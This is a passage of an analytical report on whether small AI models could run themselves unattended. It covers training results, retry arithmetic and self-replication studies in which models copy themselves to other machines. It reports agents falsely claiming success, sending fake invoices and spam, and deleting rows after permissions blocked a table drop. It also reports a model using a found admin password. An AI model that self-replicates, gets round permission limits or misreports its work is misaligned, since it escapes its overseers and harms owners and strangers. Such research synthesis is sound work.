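| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 50.4 | 5.8 | 0.9 |

How much the training added to Ornith depends heavily on which Qwen model it started from. DeepReinforce names Qwen3.5, but *Ornith-1.0-35B-Mirxa27-AEON-BF16* compares the weights and concludes that the 35B version started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. If it is right, the training added almost nothing on SWE-bench Pro, and the gain on Terminal-Bench was about half what it appears to be when measured from Qwen3.5.

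This question does not arise for the 9-billion-parameter version, because Qwen released no model of that size in the 3.6 series. CodeKK's *Ornith-1*, a copy of the project's page, gives Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores of 21.3% for Qwen3.5-9B and 43.1% for Ornith-1.0-9B. The starting score is credible, since Suvarna and colleagues independently measured 21.6%.

Still, these gains aren't due to reinforcement learning alone. A later model card, ornith-ai's *Ornith 1.5 35B*, mentions that Ornith-1.0 also had additional pretraining and "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and the final training. The scores come from DeepReinforce itself, and its Terminal-Bench runs had a generous four-hour limit. In *Ornith-1.0*, Willison (2026) gives a brief outside impression based on running a 4-bit version of the 35-billion-parameter model on his own computer. He asked it to find two pieces of code in a project,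 which it did easily over many tool calls. He could find little information about DeepReinforce.

Ornith-1.5 adds a step in which the model also invents new training tasks. On DeepSWE, the 2026 benchmark of long programming tasks, the 35-billion-parameter version rose from 0% to 22% and the 397-billion-parameter version from 8% to 56%, so the gap between them grew from 8 percentage points to 34. Frontier developers can use such training too, so it doesn't necessarily help small models catch up.

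### SERA: imitation without practice

SERA, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the main challenge to the idea that small models need reinforcement learning. Its makers trained Qwen3-32B only on recorded runs by a larger "teacher" model, GLM-4.6, which has 357 billion parameters. They produced these runs as follows:

1. The teacher gets a random function from a real project and a vague hint that it has some type of bug. It looks around and makes a change.
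2. The teacher writes a description of the change, in the style of a developer's request.
3. Starting again from the original code, the teacher tries to make the same change from the description alone.
4. A program compares the two changes line by line.

The comparison gives a score r, the share of lines in the original change that also appear in the reproduction:

r = lines found in both changes / lines in the original change.

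Almost any project is usable because this method doesn't require a working test suite. Shen and colleagues planned to keep only runs with a high r, but filtering made no clear difference with up to 7,400 training examples. Training on runs with poor matches improved the student model about as much as training on perfect ones. The researchers suggest that even a wrong solution can demonstrate useful skills, such as turning an intention into an edit. This agrees with the earlier evidence that small models lack good working habits as well as knowledge.

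These are their figures for SWE-bench Verified with a context of 32,000 tokens:

| Model | Training after Qwen3-32B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 24.4% |
| SkyRL-Agent | Reinforcement learning | 39.4% |
| DeepSWE-Preview | Reinforcement learning | 42.2% |
| SERA-32B | Imitation | 49.5% |
| GLM-4.6 (the teacher) | | 60.8% |

SERA closed 69% of the gap between the original model and its teacher. With 64,000 tokens of context, it reached 54.2%.

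Shen and colleagues put the cost of surpassing earlier fully open models at $2,000, or 40 GPU-days, including the teacher model's runs. That is about a tenth of the GPU time used for DeepSWE-Preview. Matching Devstral Small 2 at the shorter context would cost $9,000. The Decoder's *Allen AI's SERA brings open coding agents to private repos* gives costs of $400 to match earlier open results and $12,000 to match leading industry models.

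This is strong evidence that imitation is the cheaper way to improve a weak model. But reinforcement learning's disadvantage is probably smaller than it looks in the table, because SERA appeared six months after DeepSWE-Preview and used a good teacher, whose own abilities very probably owe something to reinforcement learning. The student is also largely limited by what the teacher can do, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, so imitation can't advance the frontier by itself. SERA was trained only on runs of up to 32,000 tokens. It was level with Devstral Small 2 at that context length, but at 64,000 tokens Devstral Small 2 scored 59.1%, about 5 points more than SERA.

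### New ability or more dependable?

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of eight tasks and never solves two others. Its pass@1 is 24%, and with enough attempts its pass@k approaches 80%. If training raises the 30% to 75%, pass@1 rises to 60%, but pass@k still approaches 80%. The model solves the same eight tasks more reliably but still can't solve the other two. If it had learned to solve one of those two, pass@k would have approached 90%.

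Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the original models on mathematical reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the originals caught up when both had many. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* takes a similar view and describes the original model's limits as "largely unbreached".

Agents might be different, because they can combine several steps in ways that a single answer can't. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a search tool. They trained one copy with GRPO, in groups of eight, and another by imitation on the same 200 problems. Each model then had 64 attempts at each of 300 new problems. The table shows how many out of 100 it solved at least once:

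| Kind of problem | Original | GRPO | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

In one problem of the last kind, the agent must find the name of a film's director and then look up the director's nationality. On these problems, the GRPO-trained model had a slightly lower pass@1 than the original model, 33.5% against 36.3%, but it pulled ahead by a growing margin as the number of attempts increased. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

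The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. The GRPO model solved five chained-search problems that the original never solved, and failed one that the original did solve. If the training had made no difference, a split at least that favourable to GRPO would still occur about 11% of the time. Even on mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, each model solved three problems that the other didn't. Failing all 64 attempts also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a task, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 53% chance of doing so.

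The difference between GRPO and imitation is more convincing. The GRPO model solved nine chained-search problems that the imitating model never solved, while the imitating model solved only one that the GRPO model never did. Imitation also made the model repetitive. In 64 attempts at a problem, it tried an average of 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 after GRPO. But the model was imitating 200 ideal runs built from the dataset's annotations, whereas SERA could draw on about 72,000 varied runs by its better teacher. The result may therefore be due more to narrow examples than to imitation itself.

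Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training, so Suvarna and colleagues' terminal runs allow a before-and-after comparison on more realistic work. On the easier set, TBLite, the training raised average success by 13 points but left the share of tasks solved at least once about the same, so the whole gain was in how reliably the model solved tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, average success rose by 10 points, and Tmax-9B also solved about five more of the 89 tasks at least once. These gains reflect all of the further training, which may have included methods other than reinforcement learning.

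DeepSWE-Preview has a pass@16 of 71.0% and a pass@1 of 42.2%. Judging what its training added would require the pass@16 of its base model, Qwen3-32B, in the same scaffold. If that were also around 70%, the 18-point gain in pass@1 would come almost entirely from solving tasks more reliably, not from being able to solve more of them.

GRPO can only reinforce a model's actual successes, which is a reason to expect this pattern. A model that never solves a task can't learn it directly and has to practise on easier tasks and carry the skill over. Ornith's rise from 0% to 22% on DeepSWE may be an example, but the scores are averages over a few runs and don't show whether the older model would have solved some of the tasks in 64 attempts.

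The distinction between creating an ability and making an existing one more reliable matters less in practice than in theory. An agent that completes a task once in a thousand attempts is useless to someone who needs it done tonight, and training that raises the success rate to 60% is nearly as useful to that person as training that creates the ability. Reliability is also what small models lack on moderately difficult tasks.

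### Does the training carry over?

Ornith-1.0-9B gained most on tests that resemble its training. These are the scores in CodeKK's copy of the project page, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | Ornith-1.0-9B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Terminus 2 | 21.3 | 43.1 | 21.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Code | 18.9 | 40.6 | 21.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53.2 | 69.4 | 16.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 39.7 | 52.0 | 12.3 |
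| BrowseComp (web research) | 41.5 | 44.8 | 3.3 |
| MCP-Atlas (general tool use) | 46.8 | 49.4 | 2.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 81.7 | 82.5 | 0.8 |

The gain was the same in two quite different scaffolds, neither of which the model had written, so the skill doesn't depend on one scaffold, though DeepReinforce hasn't made clear whether either was used in training. The gain also carried over well to bug-fixing in other programming languages, but only slightly to web research and general tool use. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, practice with a search tool did not change the model's performance in mathematics.

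*Nemotron-Cascade 2* tests transfer between scaffolds more directly. It trained a model in the fixed Agentless workflow, where the model cannot choose its own steps. The model then also did better in scaffolds that let it choose. Training in short, fixed stages is presumably faster than training on whole agent runs, so it could be an efficient way to prepare a model for those longer runs.

When the task is known in advance, though, training on it works better than relying on transfer from other tasks. Shen and colleagues trained a version of SERA on 8,000 runs in Django's code, at a cost of about $1,300. It solved 52.2% of the Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified, about the same as the 51.2% solved by its teacher for this test, the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. A version trained on other projects didn't match the teacher even with 16,000 runs. Specialising worked less well on Sphinx, a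 documentation tool, where the specialised model scored 37.1% and the teacher 43.5%.

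## Can a small model do the tasks needed to keep itself running?

Small models can do some of these tasks some of the time. In a test from May 2026, Qwen3.6-27B set up a working copy of itself on another computer in 33% of attempts. In a simulation, Gemma 4 31B ran a food truck at a profit for 30 days in all five runs. But nobody seems to have published a test in which a 2026 small model on a consumer graphics card had to keep itself running for days or weeks. The long runs with real money used frontier models on servers that other people maintain.

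An agent that has to keep itself running has at least five jobs:

- keeping the model served, so that the program that loads the weights always answers the scaffold's requests
- recovering when that program, the scaffold or the whole computer crashes
- obtaining computing power and paying for it
- moving to new hardware when the old machine fails or is no longer available
- coping with changes to the websites and software it relies on.

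When a small model runs on its owner's computer, the owner supplies the machine and pays for the electricity. Without an owner, the agent would have to do all five tasks itself.

### RepliBench

The broadest test of such tasks is *RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute wanted to know whether an agent could spread copies of itself across the internet without human help. It split this into four capabilities: obtaining the model's weights, setting up a copy on other machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines over time. A small open model's weights are already public, so the model would need only the last three.

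The benchmark has 20 families of tasks. The announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. The institute tested seven frontier models, and the best had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 for the hardest variants.

That is a lenient standard. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@10 is above 50% when

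p > 1 − 0.5^(1/10) = 6.7%.

An agent that fails 93% of the time would therefore still pass.

The models did best on tasks with a clear interface, such as renting a suitable machine from a cloud provider or sending cryptocurrency. They failed completely at the kind of identity check that financial services run on new customers. They also struggled to get past realistic protections around model weights and to set up an agent from scratch that kept running. In some runs, the agent stopped early or reported success when it had done nothing, as in the failures described earlier.

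Scores have risen quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 families, and two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. These figures are averages over ten attempts per task, which is a stricter measure than pass@10.

The AI Security Institute still considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to do several of them in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four in a single attempt only 13% of the time. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping access to machines, which are the skills that matter most for self-maintenance.

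The institute doesn't name the models, so its results include no score for any particular small model, and it does not appear to have published newer results in 2026. The lags measured earlier allow a rough guess. Even if Qwen3.8-27B were twelve months behind the frontier, it would match the best models of August 2025 and might also score about 60%. This assumes that its lag on these tasks is no greater than on ordinary benchmarks.

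### Keeping the server up

When an agent's model server stops, the agent can't restart it, because there is no model left to choose the next action. Something outside the model has to restart it, usually a simple supervisor program that monitors the server. The agent has to set up the supervisor correctly beforehand and repair faults that a restart doesn't fix, such as a full disk or an incompatible update.

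Of the tasks small models have been tested on, the service-configuration tasks described earlier are the closest to what a model would have to do to keep itself running. Qwen3.5-9B almost always failed them. They test fairly well whether a model can start a server, but they are a poor test of whether it can keep the server running. The test ends when the agent finishes, so a service that would fail an hour later can still pass. RepliBench's persistence tasks are more relevant, but no results for small models have been published.

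No published test seems to measure how often a small model gets its own server working again after a crash. The closest proxy is ITBench-AA, but it is weak because it tests diagnosis and not repair.

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University, 2024) describes an agent that kept failing to start a second model server. It tried to fix a suspected conflict with another program over the network port by shutting down the server running its own model, which ended the run. Other agents rebooted the machine when they got stuck. A supervisor could have restarted the server, but the agent might then have made the same mistake again.

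### Copying itself to a prepared machine

In that study, Pan and colleagues told two models to set up a running copy of themselves on the same machine. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten attempts and Llama 3.1 70B in five. In three runs, the Llama model failed to identify what the job required, such as a separate model server for the copy.

Neither of those models is small. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 models with between 1 and 123 billion parameters. Each had ten attempts at a harder version of the task:

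1. The agent requests a new container, using credentials from its instructions.
2. It transfers its weights and the scaffold's code to the container.
3. It installs the missing software and starts the model server.
4. It starts the agent program, and a tester sends a greeting to check that the copy responds.

Eleven models succeeded at least once. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts, as often as a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 30% according to the paper's results, though the introduction gives 10%. These rates are very uncertain, since seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 93%.

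Pan and colleagues at Fudan University argue that self-replication requires the new agent to work independently and have all the abilities of the original, which takes more than copying files. Earlier tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered only parts of this process and found little risk. Pan and colleagues suggest that those tests did not bring out the models' full ability.

The main objection is that the test left out most of what makes surviving outside a laboratory difficult. The agent had valid credentials, and its project folder already held the weights and the scripts for starting the server. The new container was on the same physical machine and had a data-centre graphics card with 80 GB of memory. The agent didn't have to pay for any of this. Attempts lasted at most 40 minutes for models of up to 30 billion parameters and two hours for larger ones. Nobody checked whether the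 copy would still be running a week later.

Pan and colleagues partly answer this objection. They deliberately left some necessary packages off the installation list, and they also report successful runs with incomplete software, a restricted network or too little disk space. The experiment is therefore a reasonable proxy for moving to a new machine that someone has already provided, but a poor one for finding and paying for that machine or keeping the copy running.

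### A 2026 small model that copied itself

Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI agents, published the only self-copying test of a 2026 small model that seems to exist. The agents had to copy a model and its scaffold to other computers on a network, which the researchers had deliberately left insecure. These are the success rates:

| Agent's model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |
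| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 to 19% |

The two closed models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4 and better than a Qwen model with more than four times as many parameters.

In another run, Qwen3.6-27B spread to computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India after a single prompt. Euronews (2026) reports that this took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and that the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment. If each copy had a 33% chance of success and failed copies couldn't try again, three successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so this run doesn't show that such spread is likely.

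Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI acting on its own. One expert in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* knew of no case outside the laboratory of malware using a local language model to copy itself.

The 33% figure could understate the model's ability to keep itself running, because it measures both gaining access to a computer and setting up a copy there. An agent moving to a machine that its owner had rented would need only the second skill. On the other hand, Qwen3.6-27B ran on an A100, a data-centre card with more memory than any consumer card. The result doesn't show how a 4-bit version with a shorter context would do on a home computer, or whether a copy would last longer than a few hours.

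### Changed websites and software

An agent can avoid some changes by never updating its own software, but it will then miss security fixes. Cloud providers and banks can still redesign their websites.

The nearest proxy for handling software changes is OSWorld-Pro's set of unfamiliar desktops, where Qwen3.8-27B did far worse than Claude Opus 5. This is quite a good proxy for handling a redesigned interface, though probably too harsh, since most updates change less than a whole desktop. It is harder to measure how a model handles a software change that breaks a running service, because benchmark makers try to keep the software in their containers fixed. A repeatable test would need to include planned updates while the agent is working.

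### Months with a vending machine

An agent that can do each job once may still fail over a long period. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests this with a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the takings. Each step is easy, but a run can last for 2,000 messages and usually uses about 25 million tokens.

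The researchers, from the company Andon Labs, ran each model five times. Final worth includes cash and unsold stock:

| Agent | Average final worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Person, one run | $844 | $844 | 67 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |

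The person was still selling at the end of a five-hour session, while each model, on average, stopped selling before its run ended. None of the models was open-weight, but the makers' smaller models mostly did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini.

The collapses usually began with a small misunderstanding. For example, a supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent assumed that morning that the goods had arrived, although they might not come until later in the day, so its attempt to restock the machine failed. The agents took the failure as a sign of a larger problem, rather than waiting or checking again as a person would have, and rarely recovered.

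In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept leaving its account, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. In another run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text and took no action for about 1,300 messages. A scaffold that detected malformed calls might have saved that run.

A full context doesn't explain the collapses. The agents saw only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after reaching that limit. GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it 60,000 tokens. When they removed the daily fee, it sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

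These models are now old, and newer versions of the test are harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000. In an August 2026 version with three competing machines, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition lowers prices, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the human estimate.

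*AutoVend* (2026) lists further successors, in which agents run online shops or a supermarket, and notes that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. For self-maintenance, the balance matters less than whether the agent was still working at the end.

The longest simulated run reported for a current small model appears to be 30 days of managing a food truck in FoodTruck Bench, where an agent chooses locations, menus, prices, staff and stock. AI-Radar's *Gemma 4 (31B)* gives the model's median return on investment over five runs as 1,144%, at a cost of $0.20 per run. AI-Radar also reports that in an earlier round, only 4 of 12 models avoided bankruptcy and every model that took out a loan failed. One of the 12, Gemini 3 Flash, often got stuck in endless loops when making decisions.

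Gemma's result is good evidence that a small model can make sensible decisions about money for a simulated month, but weaker evidence that it can keep working through a long run. If a $0.20 run had used 25 million tokens, as in Vending-Bench, the price would have been less than one cent per million tokens, so Gemma's runs were almost certainly much shorter.

### Real money

Frontier models have also run real businesses. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) explains that the shop made no profit because of mistakes and overgenerous discounts. A second phase went better, but the project introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra roles at once, so it is unclear which of them helped.

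By June 2026, after about a year, Andon Labs was very satisfied with the machine. The company's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Although this is the company's account of its own project, it suggests that an agent can run a simple business for months if it has a strong model and established suppliers and customers.

Agents that started from nothing did much worse. In September 2026, Bottleneck Labs told seven agents to make as much money as possible in 72 hours, and none of them earned anything. Each had a Mac mini and $300, and Build Fast with AI (2026) adds that they also had a bank account, an email address and an account for taking payments.

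According to AI Daily Digest (2026), one agent slept for more than 40 hours and another sent spam to job seekers. A third hit a limit on its email account and sent strangers fake invoices totaling $12,431. It ran on Qwen 3.8, presumably the large version rather than the 27-billion-parameter one, since the test was meant for frontier models. An agent that behaves like this could lose the email and payment accounts it depends on.

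The seven agents together spent about $2,800 running their models. That is $400 each, or $133 a day, and each started with only $300.

Running a small model on a home computer would cost much less. A computer that draws 500 watts uses 12 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs $3.60 at $0.30 per kilowatt-hour. If a $2,500 graphics card lasts three years, it adds about $2.30 a day. The agent would need to earn about $6 a day to cover both, less than a twentieth of what the frontier agents spent. No published test shows a small model earning that much real money.

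## Do unlimited retries let an unreliable agent run unattended?

Unlimited retries let an unreliable agent run unattended only when a failed attempt does no lasting harm, the model can sometimes do the task, and a reliable check can tell when the task is done. Restarting a crashed service can meet all three conditions, but making a payment usually doesn't. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking, with 20 attempts per agent at each task. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% all 20 times.

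### The case for trying again

An agent on a home computer can work all night, so its owner may not mind if it needs several attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the expected number until the first success is 1/p. An agent with a 20% success rate needs five attempts on average. It has an 89% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and a 99% chance within 20, by the earlier formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k. Even an agent with a 1% success rate succeeds after an average of 100 attempts.

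Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence for this approach in *Large Language Monkeys*. They had the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempt each bug in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, up to 250 times. The share of bugs it fixed at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best system of the time in one attempt. Retries could also be cheaper. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

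In that experiment, a bad attempt couldn't affect the next one, and the projects' own tests showed which fixes worked. An agent maintaining a live system often has neither advantage.

### When a failure can't be undone

An agent can't retry after an irreversible failure, such as deleting the only copy of some data, losing an account or spending the money. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action in a long task also limits which corrections are possible later.

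Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and fails irreversibly with probability q. Otherwise it fails harmlessly and the agent tries again. The chance E of eventual success then satisfies

E = p + (1 − p − q) × E, so E = p / (p + q).

The number of attempts has dropped out of the formula, so an agent can't raise this chance by being more patient. If it has to complete N such tasks, its chance of completing all of them is (p / (p + q))^N:

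| Irreversible failures per attempt | One task, p = 20% | 50 tasks, p = 20% | 50 tasks, p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | 0.85% | 19% |
| 0.5% | 98% | 29% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 78% | 92% |

At the same rate of irreversible failure per attempt, q, a weak agent is more likely to do lasting damage before it succeeds because it needs more attempts. This risk depends only on the ratio of q to the success rate, p, so tripling p helps as much as cutting q to a third.

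### How often do agents do lasting damage?

No published study seems to measure q for a small model doing its own upkeep, but three studies give rough figures for other work.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,518 runs, mostly of terminal tasks by large models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. It found 65 unsafe actions, of which about 49 (75%) were irreversible, so at most 1.9% of runs included an irreversible action. The count is uncertain because the two language models that classified the actions disagreed most on this question. Between 3 and 14 of the runs that did irreversible damage still counted as solved, so the formula, which treats success and damage as alternatives, gives slightly too favorable a result.

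Li and colleagues sorted failed attempts by their main visible sign. For Qwen3.8-27B, that sign was a wrong change to the stored data in 2.1% of failures. Since 48.3% of the model's attempts failed, about 1% of all its attempts ended this way. If none of those changes could be undone, the model would have a 38% chance of completing 50 tasks of average difficulty, even with unlimited retries. The same calculation gives 61% for Claude Opus 5. Qwen3.5-9B made wrong changes in about 21% of its attempts and would have only a 21% chance of completing even one task.

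These figures are only illustrative, since a person could reverse many of the changes. But some failures in the other categories may also have left bad data behind.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on small models. It tested 4-bit models on a laptop with a 12 GB graphics card, using database jobs, two-thirds of which contained a hazard, such as a vague request to free disk space. With the databases' default settings, the four main models (8 to 12 billion parameters) permanently lost protected data in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials. More than half of these cases involved only a backup copy, and the models lost original records in 1.5% to 8.1% of trials. Ordinary upkeep contains fewer hazards, so its q should be lower.

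An agent that keeps trying can also get around a safeguard. When Kaya and colleagues limited the agents' permissions, the database blocked commands to remove or empty a whole table. In the disk-space task, the agents responded by deleting rows from the same table, either with the next command or soon after, in 6 of 36 trials on one database and 8 of 36 on another. Qwen3.5-9B came across an administrator's password in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them.

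Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. These reports can't show how often such damage happens. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. An agent that doesn't notice the damage will start its next attempt from the damaged state.

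### Tasks that no number of attempts will solve

Retries helped Brown and colleagues' model much less than the simple formula predicts. If every bug had been equally hard, with a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, five attempts would have fixed 58% of them. The model needed 250 attempts to reach 56%, because it fixed some bugs easily and others almost never.

The researchers found that the share c of tasks solved at least once in k attempts often follows

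log c ≈ a × k^b,

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. Fitting this curve to the results for one and 250 attempts suggests that the model would need about 24,000 attempts per bug to reach 80%. Some models made no progress at all. The Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each.

If a share s of all tasks is impossible for an agent, the chance that N different tasks are all possible is

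(1 − s)^N.

Qwen3.8-27B never solved 54 of Li and colleagues' 507 tasks, or 10.7%. If those 54 were truly impossible for it, there would be only a 0.4% chance that it could solve every task in a random set of 50 tasks like the 507. Even if just 1% of tasks were impossible for it, the chance would be only 61%.

Some of those 54 tasks may still be possible, since a model with a 3% success rate has a 54% chance of failing 20 times in a row. Upkeep is also mostly the same jobs repeated, so N should count different jobs rather than days. An agent that can restart its server today can probably do it next month, unless the software changes.

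Other tests confirm that an agent's failures concentrate on particular tasks. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), many coding agents failed about half of the tasks in all three attempts. In one category of analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right three times in a row on any task. This concentration also has a benefit, because agents tend to keep succeeding at the tasks they can do. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that its 32-billion-parameter model completed 81.6% of a set of retail tasks in one attempt and 56.1% in all four. If its failures had been spread evenly across tasks, the second figure would have been 44%.

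Still, agents complete many tasks only some of the time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated tasks five times and found that, of the 24 tasks that succeeded at least once, only 12 succeeded every time.

When failed attempts have no consequences, retries can almost close the gap between small and large models. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that required long chains of calls to online services. The models all solved between 85.4% and 92.3% of the tasks at least once, but the share they solved all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, scored 26.3 points lower when it had to succeed all five times than on a single attempt, while the frontier models scored 2 to 4 points lower. *APIFlow-Bench* considers the all-five measure more relevant to real use, because an agent whose calls have side effects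 can't retry without consequences.

### Accepting a wrong result

An agent that retries until it succeeds needs a way to tell when it has succeeded. Suppose the verifier accepts a share t of correct results and a share f of wrong ones. The share of accepted results that are correct is then

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f).

If p = 20% and the verifier accepts every correct result and 10% of the wrong ones, then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08) = 71% of accepted results are correct. More retries don't raise this share, because the agent stops at the first result the verifier accepts. If the loss from a wrong result is more than 2.5 times the gain from a correct one, the owner would be better off without the agent.

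Impossible tasks make this worse. Every attempt fails, but the verifier has a 65% chance of accepting one within ten attempts. With unlimited retries, it is certain to accept one eventually.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short programming problems. They had models write many solutions to each problem, used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier, and then checked the accepted solutions with a much larger set of tests. The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted solutions were wrong. Some models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When wrong solutions were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10, because problems that need many attempts tend to be hard ones, where a wrong solution is more likely to pass the ordinary tests. For a weak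 model and a large penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

Tests like these don't exist for every job, so a scaffold may use another language model to judge the run. Rahman and colleagues tried six large models as judges. The best judge identified the exact step of the first mistake in only 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed terminal runs. The judges seemed much better at telling whether a run had failed at all, with best F1 scores of 70% for software runs and 88% for terminal runs. F1 combines the share of failed runs that a judge flags with the share of flagged runs that had failed.

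The F1 scores make the judges look better than they are. Three-quarters of the terminal runs in the test had failed, so a judge that called every run a failure would have scored 86%. On the software runs, the same trick would have scored 68%. The published figures make it possible to work out how two of the judges would do as verifiers for an agent with a 20% success rate:

| Judge and type of run | Wrong results accepted | Correct results accepted | Accepted results that are correct |
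|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, terminal | 2% | 20% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, terminal | 8% | 49% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, software | 18% | 45% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 68% | 83% | 23% |

In the last row, the judge adds almost nothing, because 20% of the results would be correct without it. GPT-5.5 is stricter on terminal runs, but it also rejects four out of five correct results, so the agent would need about five times as many attempts.

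A judge often has little evidence that a run failed. In about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct by itself.

Training can make a small model a better judge. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, on runs in which people had marked the mistakes. When Scout chose between several finished attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, 90.2% of its choices were correct, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81.8% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, 78.0% of Scout's choices were correct, only about 2 points above Opus's single attempts. A model of Scout's size would fit on a home graphics card, but choosing between attempts requires a separate copy of the environment for each one.

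### Fifty attempts a day

Artificial Analysis measured an average of 28.8 minutes and $3.53 per task for Qwen3.8-27B on its index, using hosted services and the highest reasoning effort. One agent working around the clock could therefore make

1,440 / 28.8 = 50 attempts a day,

at a cost of about $176. With a 20% success rate, it would complete about ten tasks, each costing five attempts, 2.4 hours and $17.65. With reasoning switched off, an attempt takes 13.3 minutes, so the agent could make 108 a day. But the model's index score drops by half, and if its success rate dropped as much, the agent would complete about as many tasks while taking twice as many chances of doing damage.

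The numbers will be different on a home graphics card. Artificial Analysis calculates the time by dividing the number of tokens the model writes by its speed, which was 64 tokens a second, so the model wrote about 110,000 tokens per task. At 30 tokens a second, writing them would take 61 minutes, and the agent could make at most 23 attempts a day. Running commands and tests would take additional time.

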